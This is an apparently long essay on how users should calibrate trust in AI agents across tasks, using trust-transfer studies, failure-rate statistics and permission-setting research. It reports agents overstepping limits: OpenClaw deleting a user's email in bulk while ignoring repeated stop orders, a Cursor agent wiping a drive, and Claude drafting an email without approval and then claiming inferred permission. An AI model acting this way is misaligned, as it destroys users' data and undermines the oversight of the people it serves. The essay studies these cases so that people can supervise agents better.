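People didn't appear to start afresh on a new task. For every 10 points higher a participant's belief was at the end of one task, their starting belief on the next was 3.0 points higher (a coefficient of 0.296, standard error 0.043). A simpler regression gave an increase of 4.3 points. Biswas and colleagues conclude that users carry a general impression of the AI from task to task.

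Part of this pattern may arise because some people trust automation more than others. They will report high beliefs at the end of one task and at the start of the next even if they carry nothing over. The study found large differences of this kind, with starting beliefs 8.4 points higher for each point on a five-point scale of general readiness to trust automation. The researchers still found carry-over after controlling for AI literacy and for how much people enjoy thinking, but that check did not include readiness to trust, the trait most obviously related to starting beliefs.

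An analysis in the paper's appendix compares each participant only with herself, which removes all stable differences between people. The coefficient falls to 0.041, which is indistinguishable from zero. This estimate is too low, though, because each person moved to a new task only twice and the two comparisons overlap. Her starting belief on the second task is an outcome in the first comparison, and it also feeds into her final belief on that task, which is a predictor in the second.

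The random order of the tasks provides better evidence, because a trusting personality can't explain any effect of the AI's actual accuracy on the previous task. Each additional percentage point of that accuracy raised trust at the start of the next task by 0.088 points (standard error 0.023). Someone who had just seen the AI get 90% of its answers right would start the next task with trust about 5 points higher than someone who had just seen it get 30% right.

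Carry-over is real, but 3 to 4 points in 10 is probably too high. For example, if those two people's final beliefs differed by 30 points and their starting beliefs differed by 5, the carry-over would be less than 2 points in 10.

### Is carry-over a mistake?

If assistants that are good at one task also tend to be good at others, success on the first task is evidence about the second. Biswas and colleagues are therefore too strict in treating any carry-over as irrational. On their view, a rational user would reset her belief completely when she moved to an unrelated task.

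How much evidence depends on how closely the abilities go together. Let ρ be the correlation between an assistant's abilities on task A and task B, as far as the user can tell in advance. If she is equally unsure about both, and her uncertainty is roughly bell-shaped, the best estimate follows a simple rule:

**change in belief about B = ρ × change in belief about A**

Suppose she expects 70% on both tasks and then learns that the assistant achieves 90% on A. If ρ is 0.3, she should now expect 76% on B. She should fully reset her trust only if ρ is zero. By this rule, the carry-over in the experiment would be rational for someone who thought the abilities were weakly to moderately correlated. The participants could not have known that the researchers had simply assigned an accuracy to each task.

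Researchers can estimate the correlation for real assistants by testing many models on many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analyzed 156 models and ten benchmarks and found that a single underlying factor accounted for 75% of the variation in scores, which implies correlations of around 0.75 between typical pairs of benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes earlier work by Ilić and Gignac in which one factor explained 65.6% of the variation. It also describes an analysis by Burnell and colleagues that separated several abilities and found that comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modeling.

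On these figures, the participants carried over too little from one task to the next. But the samples include both weak and strong models, and much of the correlation arises because weak models are bad at everything. A user who knows she has one of the best current models has already ruled out the weak ones, and within a narrow group of strong models, being better at one task is a weaker sign that a model will be better at another.

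Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found signs of this in successive generations of models. Among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, scores on four benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.90. Among four released from September 2024 onward, the average was 0.43, though Krakauer acknowledges that four models are far too few to establish a trend. Krakauer also found that some pairs of abilities were almost unrelated. For example, scores on a coding test and a hard test of general knowledge had a correlation of 0.04.

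Benchmarks are also much broader than the tasks a user hands over. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that a model's performance varied widely between prediction tasks based on the same dataset, and that the subject matter did not explain the differences. It recommends testing a model on the particular task, because results for the subject as a whole can mislead. If the software owner's assistant answers one sales tax question well, it may still answer the next one badly, and success with her files is even less certain.

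*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect such unevenness to last. It places tasks along a line, with scattered points where the AI knows the answer. Between points the AI guesses from the nearest ones, so it is reliable near a point and unreliable in the middle of a wide gap. Gans compares this to a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 and 8 meters. The average span is 5 meters, but a person crossing covers 80% of the distance on long spans, so the span under her feet averages 6.8 meters. Similarly, a user meets the AI's weak areas more often than an average over the gaps would suggest. Improving the AI is like adding supports to the bridge. Doubling them shrinks the spans to 1 and 4 meters, but she still spends 80% of the crossing on the long ones. The errors become smaller but no more evenly spread. This argument rests on a simplified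 model rather than measurements, but it fits the uneven results that Kelly and colleagues found between versions of the same task.

How much trust should carry over between tasks therefore depends on how well the user already knows the assistant. When the assistant is new to her, a good result on almost any task should raise her expectations for all the others, because she is still finding out whether it is any good. After months of use, she knows how good it is in general, so another excellent letter should affect little besides her trust in its letters. If its maker then replaces the underlying model, she again has reason to use results on one task to judge how it will do on others.

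None of these correlations concern respect for limits, which still needs evidence of its own.

### Trust spreads further between similar tasks

A single value of ρ is also too crude, because success at changing code should affect trust in the assistant's tests more than trust in its letters. Soh, Xie and colleagues (2019) showed in *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction* that people's trust in robots spreads unevenly in this way.

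The study's 32 participants judged a real household robot, which picked up objects and moved around a room, and a self-driving car in virtual reality, which parked and handled junctions and roundabouts. For each machine, participants first sorted twelve tasks by type and difficulty. They then rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted it to do three of the tasks, watched it either succeed twice or fail twice at other tasks, and rated the same three again.

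Participants' trust changed for both types of task, but significantly more for the type they had just watched. After participants watched the household robot, their trust in it for a similar task differed from their trust in it for the watched task by 0.28 points on average, compared with 1.78 points for a task of the other type.

People who saw the machine succeed at a hard task also trusted it with easier ones, but success at an easy task did little to raise their trust in it for harder ones. In the driving experiment, after people watched the machine do one task, their trust in it for an easier task differed by 1.25 points from their trust in it for the task they had watched, compared with 2.43 points for a harder task. The loss of trust after a failure seemed to carry over in the opposite direction, from easy tasks to hard ones, but the evidence for this was weaker.

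Soh and colleagues also gave participants a standard questionnaire about their trust in the robot as a whole. The answers correlated at 0.93 to 0.94 with trust in tasks of the same type and difficulty as the ones participants had just watched, but only at 0.5 to 0.6 with trust in tasks of the other type. People asked to rate the robot as a whole seem to rate mostly what they last saw it do, which is another reason to doubt surveys that measure trust with one general question.

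The researchers modeled this pattern with a Gaussian process, a way of learning about many related quantities at once. Each task is like a point on a map, where tasks that people see as similar lie close together. The model learns these positions from the words that describe the tasks. When the robot succeeds or fails at one task, trust changes most at that point and less at points further away. In effect, each pair of tasks has its own ρ, which shrinks as the distance between them grows. A separate part of the model can represent how hard each task looks beforehand, so that success at an easy task doesn't automatically raise trust in a hard one. This model and two related ones predicted people's ratings better than models that treat trust as a single number.

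The experiment was small and tested ratings rather than reliance, since participants didn't depend on anything the robots did. It still explains a weakness in the assistant experiment. Most people see grammar, travel and picture questions as very different, so trust probably carries over less between them than it would between, say, two kinds of programming work.

### Judging which tasks are similar

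A map like this helps only if tasks that seem similar to the user are also similar for the machine. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people use a language model's performance on one question to predict its performance on another. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had done on a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgments on questions from 79 tasks, including law, chemistry and logic puzzles.

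For most pairs of questions picked at random, people did not change their estimate. This is compatible with the carry-over between grammar and picture questions, because one answer is very little evidence. Someone with a tally of nine whose estimate starts at 60 should raise it by 4 points after one correct answer on the same task. If she carries over three-tenths of that, her estimate for another task rises by about 1 point, which few people would bother to report.

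When people did generalize, they did so consistently. Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model to predict which pairs of questions would change somebody's mind. Given one pair that had changed a belief and one that hadn't, it correctly identified which was which 81% of the time. Wrong answers were more likely to change a belief than right ones. One participant explained that a model would manage a question because "This question is just math", and another lowered an estimate because the model "had a problem with an easy question".

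These are sensible ways to judge a person. Somebody who can calculate how consumption responds to income can nearly always do basic arithmetic, but Llama 2, one of the models in the study, got a question of the first kind right and one of the second kind wrong. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, call the habit of judging models as if they were people anthropomorphic generalization, and give other examples where it fails. One model could reliably work out (9/5)x + 32 but not (7/5)x + 31. To a person these are the same problem, but the first formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, so it will have appeared far more often in the model's training text.

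In a small additional experiment, Vafa and colleagues compared how well people's predictions matched the answers of other people and of language models. The experiment covered only two tasks, high school chemistry and logical deduction, with 585 pairs of questions. When participants were confident that an answer would be right, or confident that it would be wrong, their prediction was correct more often if the answer came from a person than if it came from a model.

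The researchers told participants that the answers came from a mixture of people and AI systems, but not which was which. The experiment therefore shows that people's ordinary way of generalizing fits people better than it fits models, but not how well participants would predict an AI if they knew it was one.

The models in that study are now several generations old, and some of the particular failures have probably disappeared. Later work gives a mixed picture of whether human intuition has become a better guide:

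- He, Shorrer and Xia (2026), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, asked people to predict what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf in problems about risk, patience, generosity and strategy. In every problem, the average prediction was closer to what people chose than to what the model chose. People predicted other people's choices much more accurately, and those with more experience of AI did no better at predicting the model.
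- *SciPredict* (2026) tested whether models could predict the results of scientific experiments. Models were more accurate on questions that human experts rated as easier and more feasible, whereas the models' own ratings were a poor guide.
- *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) gave everyday causal reasoning problems to 142 people and 46 models and found that both tended to make mistakes on the same ones.

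These studies measure different things, and none repeats the test by Vafa and colleagues. The first concerns choices that have no right answer, and GPT-4o is now an old model. The other two suggest that a task's difficulty for people is sometimes a useful clue to its difficulty for a model, but in *Humanity's First Exam* the relationship was nearly reversed. The clue seems to work in some areas and mislead in others, and users usually won't know which kind of area they are in.

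Asking the assistant how well it will do a new job doesn't solve the problem either. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* found that models' ratings of their own skill at a described task were comparatively unreliable, which agrees with the result from *SciPredict*. The user will learn more from a few trials on the new job than from her sense of how similar it is to the old one or from the assistant's self-rating.

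### Expected competence and the wish for approval

Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people may carry their view of an agent's competence from one task to the next but decide separately for each task how much control to keep. This could explain how trust can carry over between tasks even though the students who used OpenClaw wanted it to ask before sending an email but not before comparing internships.

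This would make sense because, in the checking rule, only p depends on the assistant's competence, while the other three quantities depend mainly on the task. After seeing an excellent internship comparison, a user can reasonably expect a good email too and still want to read it first.

The assistant experiment contains a hint of the same separation. At the same level of belief in the AI's accuracy, participants' odds of delegating were about three times as high for picture questions as for grammar questions. Something about the task other than how well they expected the AI to do it therefore affected their reliance. This may have been lower confidence in their own answers about pictures, which the estimate did not take into account.

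Neither study tests the explanation directly. Biswas and colleagues didn't ask whether people wanted to approve the AI's answers, and a wrong answer mattered about as much on one task as on another. Pochampally and colleagues asked about trust and approval only after each task, so they can't show what students expected beforehand. To test the explanation directly, researchers could vary how well an agent does on a first task. Before a second task with higher stakes, they could ask people how well they expect the agent to do and whether they want to approve its actions. If the explanation is right, the agent's performance on the first task should affect people's expectations much more than their desire to approve its actions.

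The separation can protect a user only if she notices that the stakes have changed. She will know that an email will reach somebody else, but she can more easily miss that a request to "tidy up the shared drive" may involve deleting files for good. If she doesn't realize this, she has no reason to ask for more control than she had over the last task, and she may judge the assistant only by its good work on her letters.

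## What a run of successes does and does not prove

An assistant's record of deleting files is the best evidence of how well it will delete them in future. Suppose the user with the shared drive has watched it do fifty clean-ups without a mistake. An assistant with a 2% chance of a harmful error on each job would still have a 36% chance of that record (0.98^50), so she can't rule out that error rate when deciding whether to stop checking the list of files before each clean-up.

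### The rule of three

If the assistant fails at a rate p, and each run is independent of the others, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The higher the failure rate, the less likely such a record becomes. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with it, set the chance at 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

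**p ≈ 3/n**

By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n runs without a failure is 3/n. If the true rate were any higher, a clean record of that length would occur less than 5% of the time. Fifty clean runs therefore support only the claim that the failure rate is below 6%. It takes 300 to support a claim of below 1%, and about 3,000 to support a claim of below 1 in 1,000.

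Eypasch and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember the rule when reading about keyhole operations with no serious complications. They applied it to published series in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. The true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 in one series and 12 in 100 in another.

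The length of record a user needs depends on how serious an error would be. With the invented figures from the checking rule, she could skip the check on a deletion if harmful errors were rarer than one in 45 with a backup, or one in 18,000 without. By the rule of three, she would need 135 deletions without a harmful error with a backup, and 54,000 without one. At one clean-up a week, that would take two and a half years with the backup and about a thousand years without. If the assistant also makes twenty code changes a day, she will have 300 results for code changes within three weeks. A record is therefore less useful for tasks that are rarer and whose errors are more serious.

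A run of successes may contain fewer independent trials than it seems to. Because a model's errors tend to recur on the same prompts, fifty repeats of one request are closer to one trial than to fifty. Similarly, a single command that correctly deletes 300 files counts as only one success.

Failures that she doesn't notice also make the record look better than it is. If she notices only one wrong deletion in five, 300 apparently clean runs show that the rate of noticed failures is below 1%, but the true rate could be as high as 5%. On a shared drive, people may not miss a file for months, so the most recent runs provide little evidence yet.

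### The chance that the next run fails

The rule of three gives a pessimistic limit. For a best guess, she can use the tally of successes and failures from the Beta-binomial model. If she begins by treating every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely (a *uniform prior*), her tally starts at one success and one failure. After fifty clean deletions it is 51 successes and one failure, so the chance that the next deletion fails is 1 in 52, or about 1.9%.

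The checking rule uses averages, so this figure suits it better. It lowers the number of clean runs she needs without a backup from 54,000 to about 18,000, which would still take her almost 350 years.

A uniform prior is a strange starting point, though, because it implies an even chance that the assistant fails more than half the time, and nobody would give such an assistant access to a shared drive. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, show that the choice of prior matters a great deal when there are no failures in the data. Another standard way to represent ignorance starts with half a success and half a failure. After the same fifty deletions, it gives a 1 in 102 chance of failure.

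Winkler and colleagues recommend using whatever is already known. In their example, 167 patients receive a new contrast agent, a substance that makes medical scans clearer, and none has a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the risk. But doctors know that the old agent causes serious reactions in about 0.15% of patients. If they start from a belief based on that figure, the upper limit from the same 167 patients is 0.11%.

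The user could do the same if she had good test results from elsewhere. Suppose those tests showed one harmful deletion in 500 runs, and she gave them as much weight as 500 runs of her own. Her fifty clean runs would then lower the expected failure rate only from 0.20% to 0.18%. Nearly all of her confidence would come from the outside tests, so she would need to be sure they used the same assistant on similar folders.

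### Why testing cannot prove very high reliability

Engineers who build software for aircraft and nuclear plants face a much harder version of this problem. Some aircraft systems must have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked how far testing could show that a system meets such a standard. They found that if software has run for some period without failing, and an observer knows nothing else about it, there is an even chance that it will fail before it has run for the same period again. The observer would therefore have to watch it run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, before expecting even odds that it would run for another billion without failing.

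The same pattern holds for the shared drive. With a uniform prior, the risk of failure on the next deletion after fifty clean ones is 1 in 52. The chance that the next fifty all succeed is 51/101, so the chance of at least one failure among them is about even.

Starting with a more favorable belief doesn't remove the difficulty. Littlewood and Strigini considered an observer who sees software run for 1,000 hours without failure and wants to conclude that it has an even chance of lasting a million. In their examples, she could conclude this only if she had thought the odds were close to even before the test, so the test itself added almost nothing to her confidence.

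*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) reaffirms the earlier message but rejects the common reading that it set one fixed limit for all software. The limit depends on the system and the evidence available. The paper also notes that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, which shifted the doubt to whether the tests themselves could be trusted.

The user is in a similar position. She could have the assistant clean up thousands of copies of a folder at little cost and no risk, but the results would help her only if that folder resembled the ones on the shared drive.

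### A small test inbox and a large real one

These calculations all assume that the next case resembles the earlier ones. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, works on making AI systems do what people intend. She described what can happen when the next case is different.

For weeks, Yue had used OpenClaw, the agent from the student experiment, on a small test inbox. In February 2026 she asked it to check her real inbox too, suggest what to archive or delete, and do nothing until she told it to. Instead, it began removing her email in bulk.

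Yue posted screenshots on X on 23 February, and Willison (2026) describes them on his weblog. At six in the evening she asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it not to do that, then to stop, then to stop again in capitals. The agent kept running commands. One, which it labeled a "nuclear option", was to trash everything in the inbox from before 15 February that wasn't on a list of emails to keep. Yue couldn't stop the agent from her phone, so she ran to the computer it was running on and shut it down. The agent later put the damage at hundreds of emails, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*.

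Yue called it a rookie mistake. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her explanation: "Got overconfident because this workflow had been working on my toy inbox".

Yue attributed the failure to *compaction*. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, which has to hold both the user's instructions and the emails the agent reads. When a conversation approaches the limit, OpenClaw replaces the older messages with a summary and keeps the recent ones intact, as OpenClaw's *Compaction* explains. Yue said her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and her instruction to wait was lost.

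If she is right, the test inbox could not have exposed the problem, because it was too small to trigger the compaction that lost the instruction. Even 3,000 clean runs would have supported a failure rate "below 1 in 1,000" only for small inboxes.

A longer job also gives an agent more chances to go wrong. In *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026), a former OpenAI engineer says that a system with 95% accuracy on each step becomes chaotic over twenty steps. If errors are independent, it will complete all twenty correctly only 36% of the time. A record of success on short jobs can therefore make an agent look much safer than it will be on a long one.

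Much of this story rests on Yue's account alone, including the weeks of good service, the difference in size between the inboxes, and the loss of her instruction. The screenshots that support her description of the commands and the ignored messages also come from her. News reports add little independent evidence. For example, *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) retells what she posted. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes the events as reported by her and lists a single press article. OpenClaw's documentation shows that compaction could have caused the failure, but not that it did.

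Yue's explanation, that the agent lost her instruction during compaction, could account for why it didn't wait for approval, but not why it carried on after she told it to stop. Those messages were recent, and compaction is supposed to leave recent messages alone. Some readers pointed out that OpenClaw has a built-in response to a plain "stop" message, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*. Yue's messages contained other words too, which may be why they didn't stop the agent.

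Someone on X suggested that the agent still had instructions to "be proactive". Yue replied that she had deleted all the ones she could find but might have missed something, and that she hadn't figured this part out yet. But if the same instructions applied to the test inbox, where the agent had worked well, they can't be the whole explanation.

Yue could have made her trial more informative by using a full-sized copy of her real inbox. She could also have moved up in stages, from a hundred emails to a thousand and then ten thousand, and treated each increase as a partly new task.

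### A good year before a mass deletion

Months of real work are usually better evidence than a trial, but they can still miss a rare failure. *Cursor Agent Completely Wiped My C: Drive and Deleted Everything* (2026), a post on the forum of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, describes such a case. The user had subscribed for over a year and wrote that the model had been "always on point". Then the user asked the agent to clone a Git repository, which copies a project's code and history onto the computer. The agent deleted hundreds of thousands of files, including almost everything on the desktop and in the documents folder, and the user had no backup.

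This is a single unverified account. A Cursor employee who saw the user's screenshot explained that the agent had written a command to delete a folder from an earlier build, in case it still contained files. According to the employee, Windows parsed the command's quotation marks incorrectly, so the deletion spread far beyond that folder. But this explanation relied on evidence from the user, none of which covered the year of good service.

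If the account is true, the failure isn't surprising. Suppose the user made twenty requests each working day, or about 5,000 in a year. A year without a harmful failure would be evidence that fewer than about one request in 1,700 causes one. But Littlewood and Strigini's result implies that someone with no other information should still expect a roughly even chance of a harmful failure in the following year.

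Even that overstates what the record shows, because few of those requests would have involved deleting a folder, and fewer still this problem with quotation marks. Littlewood and Strigini observed that software tends to fail because of specific, non-obvious combinations of events, not because some identifiable stress gets too high. Yue's inbox was obviously different because it was much larger, but the Cursor user had little reason to test how Windows would handle quotation marks in a command that nobody had asked for.

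Neither case shows how common these failures are, because people post about an agent deleting their files but rarely about long periods without such a failure.

### When a record goes out of date

The Cursor user was running a model called Composer 2.5. The version number suggests that earlier models may have done some of that year's good work, so the record of successes may not all come from the model that deleted the files.

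A track record reflects the model, its tools, and the user's checks together, so it may not hold after any of them changes. A new model may interpret dates differently. An updated tool may permanently delete files that the previous version moved to the trash. If the user turns on auto-approve, the errors she used to catch when approving each action will go through, so her old results will make the new setup look safer than it is.

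An update that fixes a known fault can also introduce a new one. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much a bad fix can increase the failure rate. They saw no way to become confident in a fix except to run the software for a long time without seeing a failure caused by the fix. In some large systems, repairs eventually became as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

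An assistant's old record still provides some information after a change, since the new version usually has a lot in common with the old one. The user can count each old result as a fraction of a new one. For example, if the user gives old results a weight of 0.2 after a change of model, 50 successes and one failure count as 10 successes and 0.2 failures.

| | Old results at full weight | Old results at a weight of 0.2 |
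|---|---|---|
| Successes and failures | 50 and 1 | 10 and 0.2 |
| Expected failure rate | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Expected rate after one new failure | 3.8% | 10.7% |
| Expected rate after ten new successes instead | 1.6% | 1.0% |

Discounting leaves her expected failure rate at 2% but makes it easier to change. One new failure now raises it to about 11%, compared with about 4% using the full counts. New successes also lower it more. If she has reason to think the new model is better or worse, she should change the expected failure rate as well.

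Discounting also weakens the evidence from a perfect record. At a weight of 0.2, 300 runs without a failure count as 60, so the rule of three supports a failure rate below 5% instead of below 1%.

No formula gives the right weight. Littlewood and Strigini noted that engineers had no convincing measure of how similar two software products are, and a user comparing two versions of an assistant has the same problem. A weight close to 1 would suit a small change to the tool, and a weight close to 0 would suit a change to how the assistant carries out the task. The weight can also differ between tasks. For example, a new email tool is a reason to discount the assistant's record on sending letters, but not its record on changing code.

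Some changes happen without the user's knowledge, so she might also gradually give old results less weight. If she multiplies the weight of every past result by 0.9 each month, her record will never count for more than ten months of results, however long she uses the assistant. At 400 code changes a month, that is up to 4,000 results, enough for a perfect record to support a failure rate below about 0.08%. At four deletions a month, it is only 40, and a perfect record could never support a rate below 7.5%.

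## How permission settings put trust into practice, and where approval fails

A user's trust affects what an agent does mainly through its permission settings, which determine when the agent has to stop and wait for approval. If the user with four jobs trusts the agent to change code but not to delete files, she needs settings that treat the two differently. Some products don't have such settings, and people who do have them often apply them so broadly that both actions get the same treatment.

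### Six kinds of setting

Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex combine several kinds of permission setting. Agents for everyday work offer some of them too.

| Setting | What the user does | Can it express different trust for different tasks? |
|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | Answers a permission prompt before the agent acts | Yes, if she reads every prompt |
| Approve a plan | Reads an outline before the agent starts | Yes, but she doesn't see the individual actions |
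| Allow or forbid kinds of action | Writes rules, such as "always allow the tests" or "never send email" | Yes, in advance, though by kind of action and not by purpose |
| Closed workspace (a *sandbox*) | Confines the agent to certain folders, often without internet access | Yes, if she sets up a separate workspace for each job |
| Auto-approve | Lets everything run | Only by turning it on for some sessions and off for others |
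| Automated check | Lets a second AI model approve or block actions | Partly, since the maker decides which actions are risky and she can add rules |

Users can write rules for task-specific trust when they have time to think, but a rule about one action may not suit every task that involves it. Deleting a file is harmless in a code project under version control and dangerous on a shared drive with no backup, so a single rule about deletion will be too strict for one or too loose for the other.

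Combining rules with workspaces solves most of this. She could let the agent edit freely inside the code folder, read web pages for the research, and draft letters but not send them. She could keep the shared drive outside the workspace until she wants it cleaned up, and then require the agent to show her the list of files before it starts.

Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, similarly advises basing an agent's freedom on how well someone can verify and undo its work, not on the name of the task. By that standard, rewriting a payment system with strong tests and easy rollback can justify more freedom than automating documentation when nobody has a reliable source to check it against.

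Many people write rules that are far too broad. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that by June 2026 about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed any command starting with "python". A Python program can do almost anything on a computer, including delete files, so such a rule is close to full auto-approve. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts turned off.

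*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same habit among OpenAI's staff. OpenAI recommends allowing a specific command instead, such as the one that runs a project's tests.

Some products leave the user little to adjust. Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026 for *How Agents Ask for Permission*. The Claude chatbot had a separate setting for each tool, with the options "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". Even under "Needs approval", it created an email draft without asking, and when questioned it claimed to have inferred permission from the request. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked about every action that needed permission and offered no way to approve any in advance. Its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser and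 opened Gmail freely. Codex let users turn its automated check on or off only for a whole session, not for individual tools.

### People distinguish between actions but avoid firm rules

Most software practitioners say they are warier of some requests than others. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and 107 of those surveyed answered the questions about permissions. Nearly all (98%) were more willing to let an agent read than to grant it other kinds of permission. 69% were less willing to let it delete files, and 23% would never allow deletion. Just over three-quarters said they looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

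These are volunteers describing their own habits, but, like the students who used OpenClaw, they seem to react more to the individual action than to the type of work.

A permission can also cover more than the user intended. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project. The agent changed other projects too, which its settings allowed but the interviewee had not authorized.

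In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested whether people without a software background would do better if they set rules in advance. The 113 participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. It proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what they had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or permanently deleting an old timesheet.

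One group approved or refused each action. In another, an AI model approved some actions and referred the rest to the participant. The last group began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

The people who wrote rules blocked the smallest share of unrequested actions, about 40%, compared with 60% in the group that approved each action and 54% in the group with the AI model. The difference from the group that approved each action was statistically significant, but the difference from the group with the AI model was not after correction for multiple comparisons.

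The rules failed mainly because most of them left the decision to a later prompt. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were prompted about. For private information, "never" would have blocked both unrequested actions without interfering with anything participants had asked for. Yet 23 of the 35 people in this group chose "ask", and they then approved about 70% of requests to read their bank transactions or private messages.

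It isn't clear why participants approved so much. The strictest had chosen "never" and so saw fewer prompts, which would raise the approval rate among the rest. But that can't explain the lower protection overall, because the 40% includes everything their "never" rules blocked. Perhaps choosing "ask" felt like a precaution in itself, so people were less careful afterwards. The experiment didn't test this, and no participant had real money or messages at risk.

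In the group with the AI model, the problem was instead that participants approved 46% of the unrequested actions, even though the model referred all seven to them. An automated check that refers uncertain actions to a person still relies on that person to reject the ones she doesn't want.

### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

How people use these settings over time could show whether they stay careful as their trust grows. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) tracked this in Claude Code, which then asked for approval by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% among those who had reached 750 sessions.

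Interruptions rose as well. People with around ten sessions behind them interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change in how people supervise as they gain experience, from approving each step to watching the agent work and stepping in when necessary. A less reassuring interpretation is that people become careless as the agent keeps succeeding, and that they interrupt more for reasons unrelated to safety.

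The data rule out only the crudest version of carelessness, in which everyone turns on auto-approve and walks away. Several things other than closer monitoring could have raised the interruption rate:

- A user who approves each action can stop the agent by refusing a prompt. Under auto-approve she has to interrupt it, so interruptions would rise even if she were no more watchful than before.
- Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more guidance. Anthropic acknowledges this possibility.
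- People who reach 750 sessions may have been different from the start. The analysis covered accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so reaching that number by the time of publication took about five sessions a day.

Users most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by cases where the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Some of those corrections may have prevented harm, but the categories don't separate dangerous commands from misunderstood requests.

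In Salerno and colleagues' survey, about 69% of respondents said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents when necessary, while 34% admitted to having become less careful about permission requests over time. These two groups could easily overlap.

To decide between the readings, researchers would need to know which tasks people auto-approve and how often they stop a harmful action in time when auto-approve is on. Anthropic's figures would be the same whether a user who auto-approves in 40% of her sessions chose the ones in which mistakes are easy to undo or had stopped thinking about the setting.

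The study also examined about a million actions by agents that other companies and developers had built on Anthropic's models. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but the risk grows over a long job. If such actions were spread evenly, an agent that took 100 actions would have a 55% chance of taking at least one that it couldn't undo (1 − 0.992^100). In practice, irreversible actions probably cluster in certain kinds of work, which is a reason to set permissions by task. Claude estimated the 0.8% by judging each action from its context, and it couldn't always tell a real action from a test.

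### What a 97% approval rate means

By August 2026, Claude Code users were accepting 97% of permission prompts, according to an Anthropic article. Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Both articles treat the high rate as a sign that people approve prompts without reading them.

The approval rate alone can't show how well a reviewer catches dangerous commands. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of all commands. Judging a reviewer therefore requires checking whether the few commands they refused were the dangerous ones.

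Users rejected 39% of plans, so they don't approve everything an agent proposes. A plan arrives once, in ordinary language, and concerns what users want, which they know best. A permission prompt, by contrast, may show only a line of code, and hundreds can arrive in a day. But users can reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach. In the experiment by He and colleagues, most people trusted flawed plans that looked plausible, so a high rejection rate doesn't prove that users catch harmful plans.

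The approval prompt often lacks the information a careful reader would need. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80, the user had turned on auto-approve. In 31, the prompt had shown a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a user who approves a routine-looking request to run a setup script also approves whatever the script contains.

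### An experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic directly tested whether people notice dangerous commands by hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

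The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated check, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The published totals also give the overlap:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

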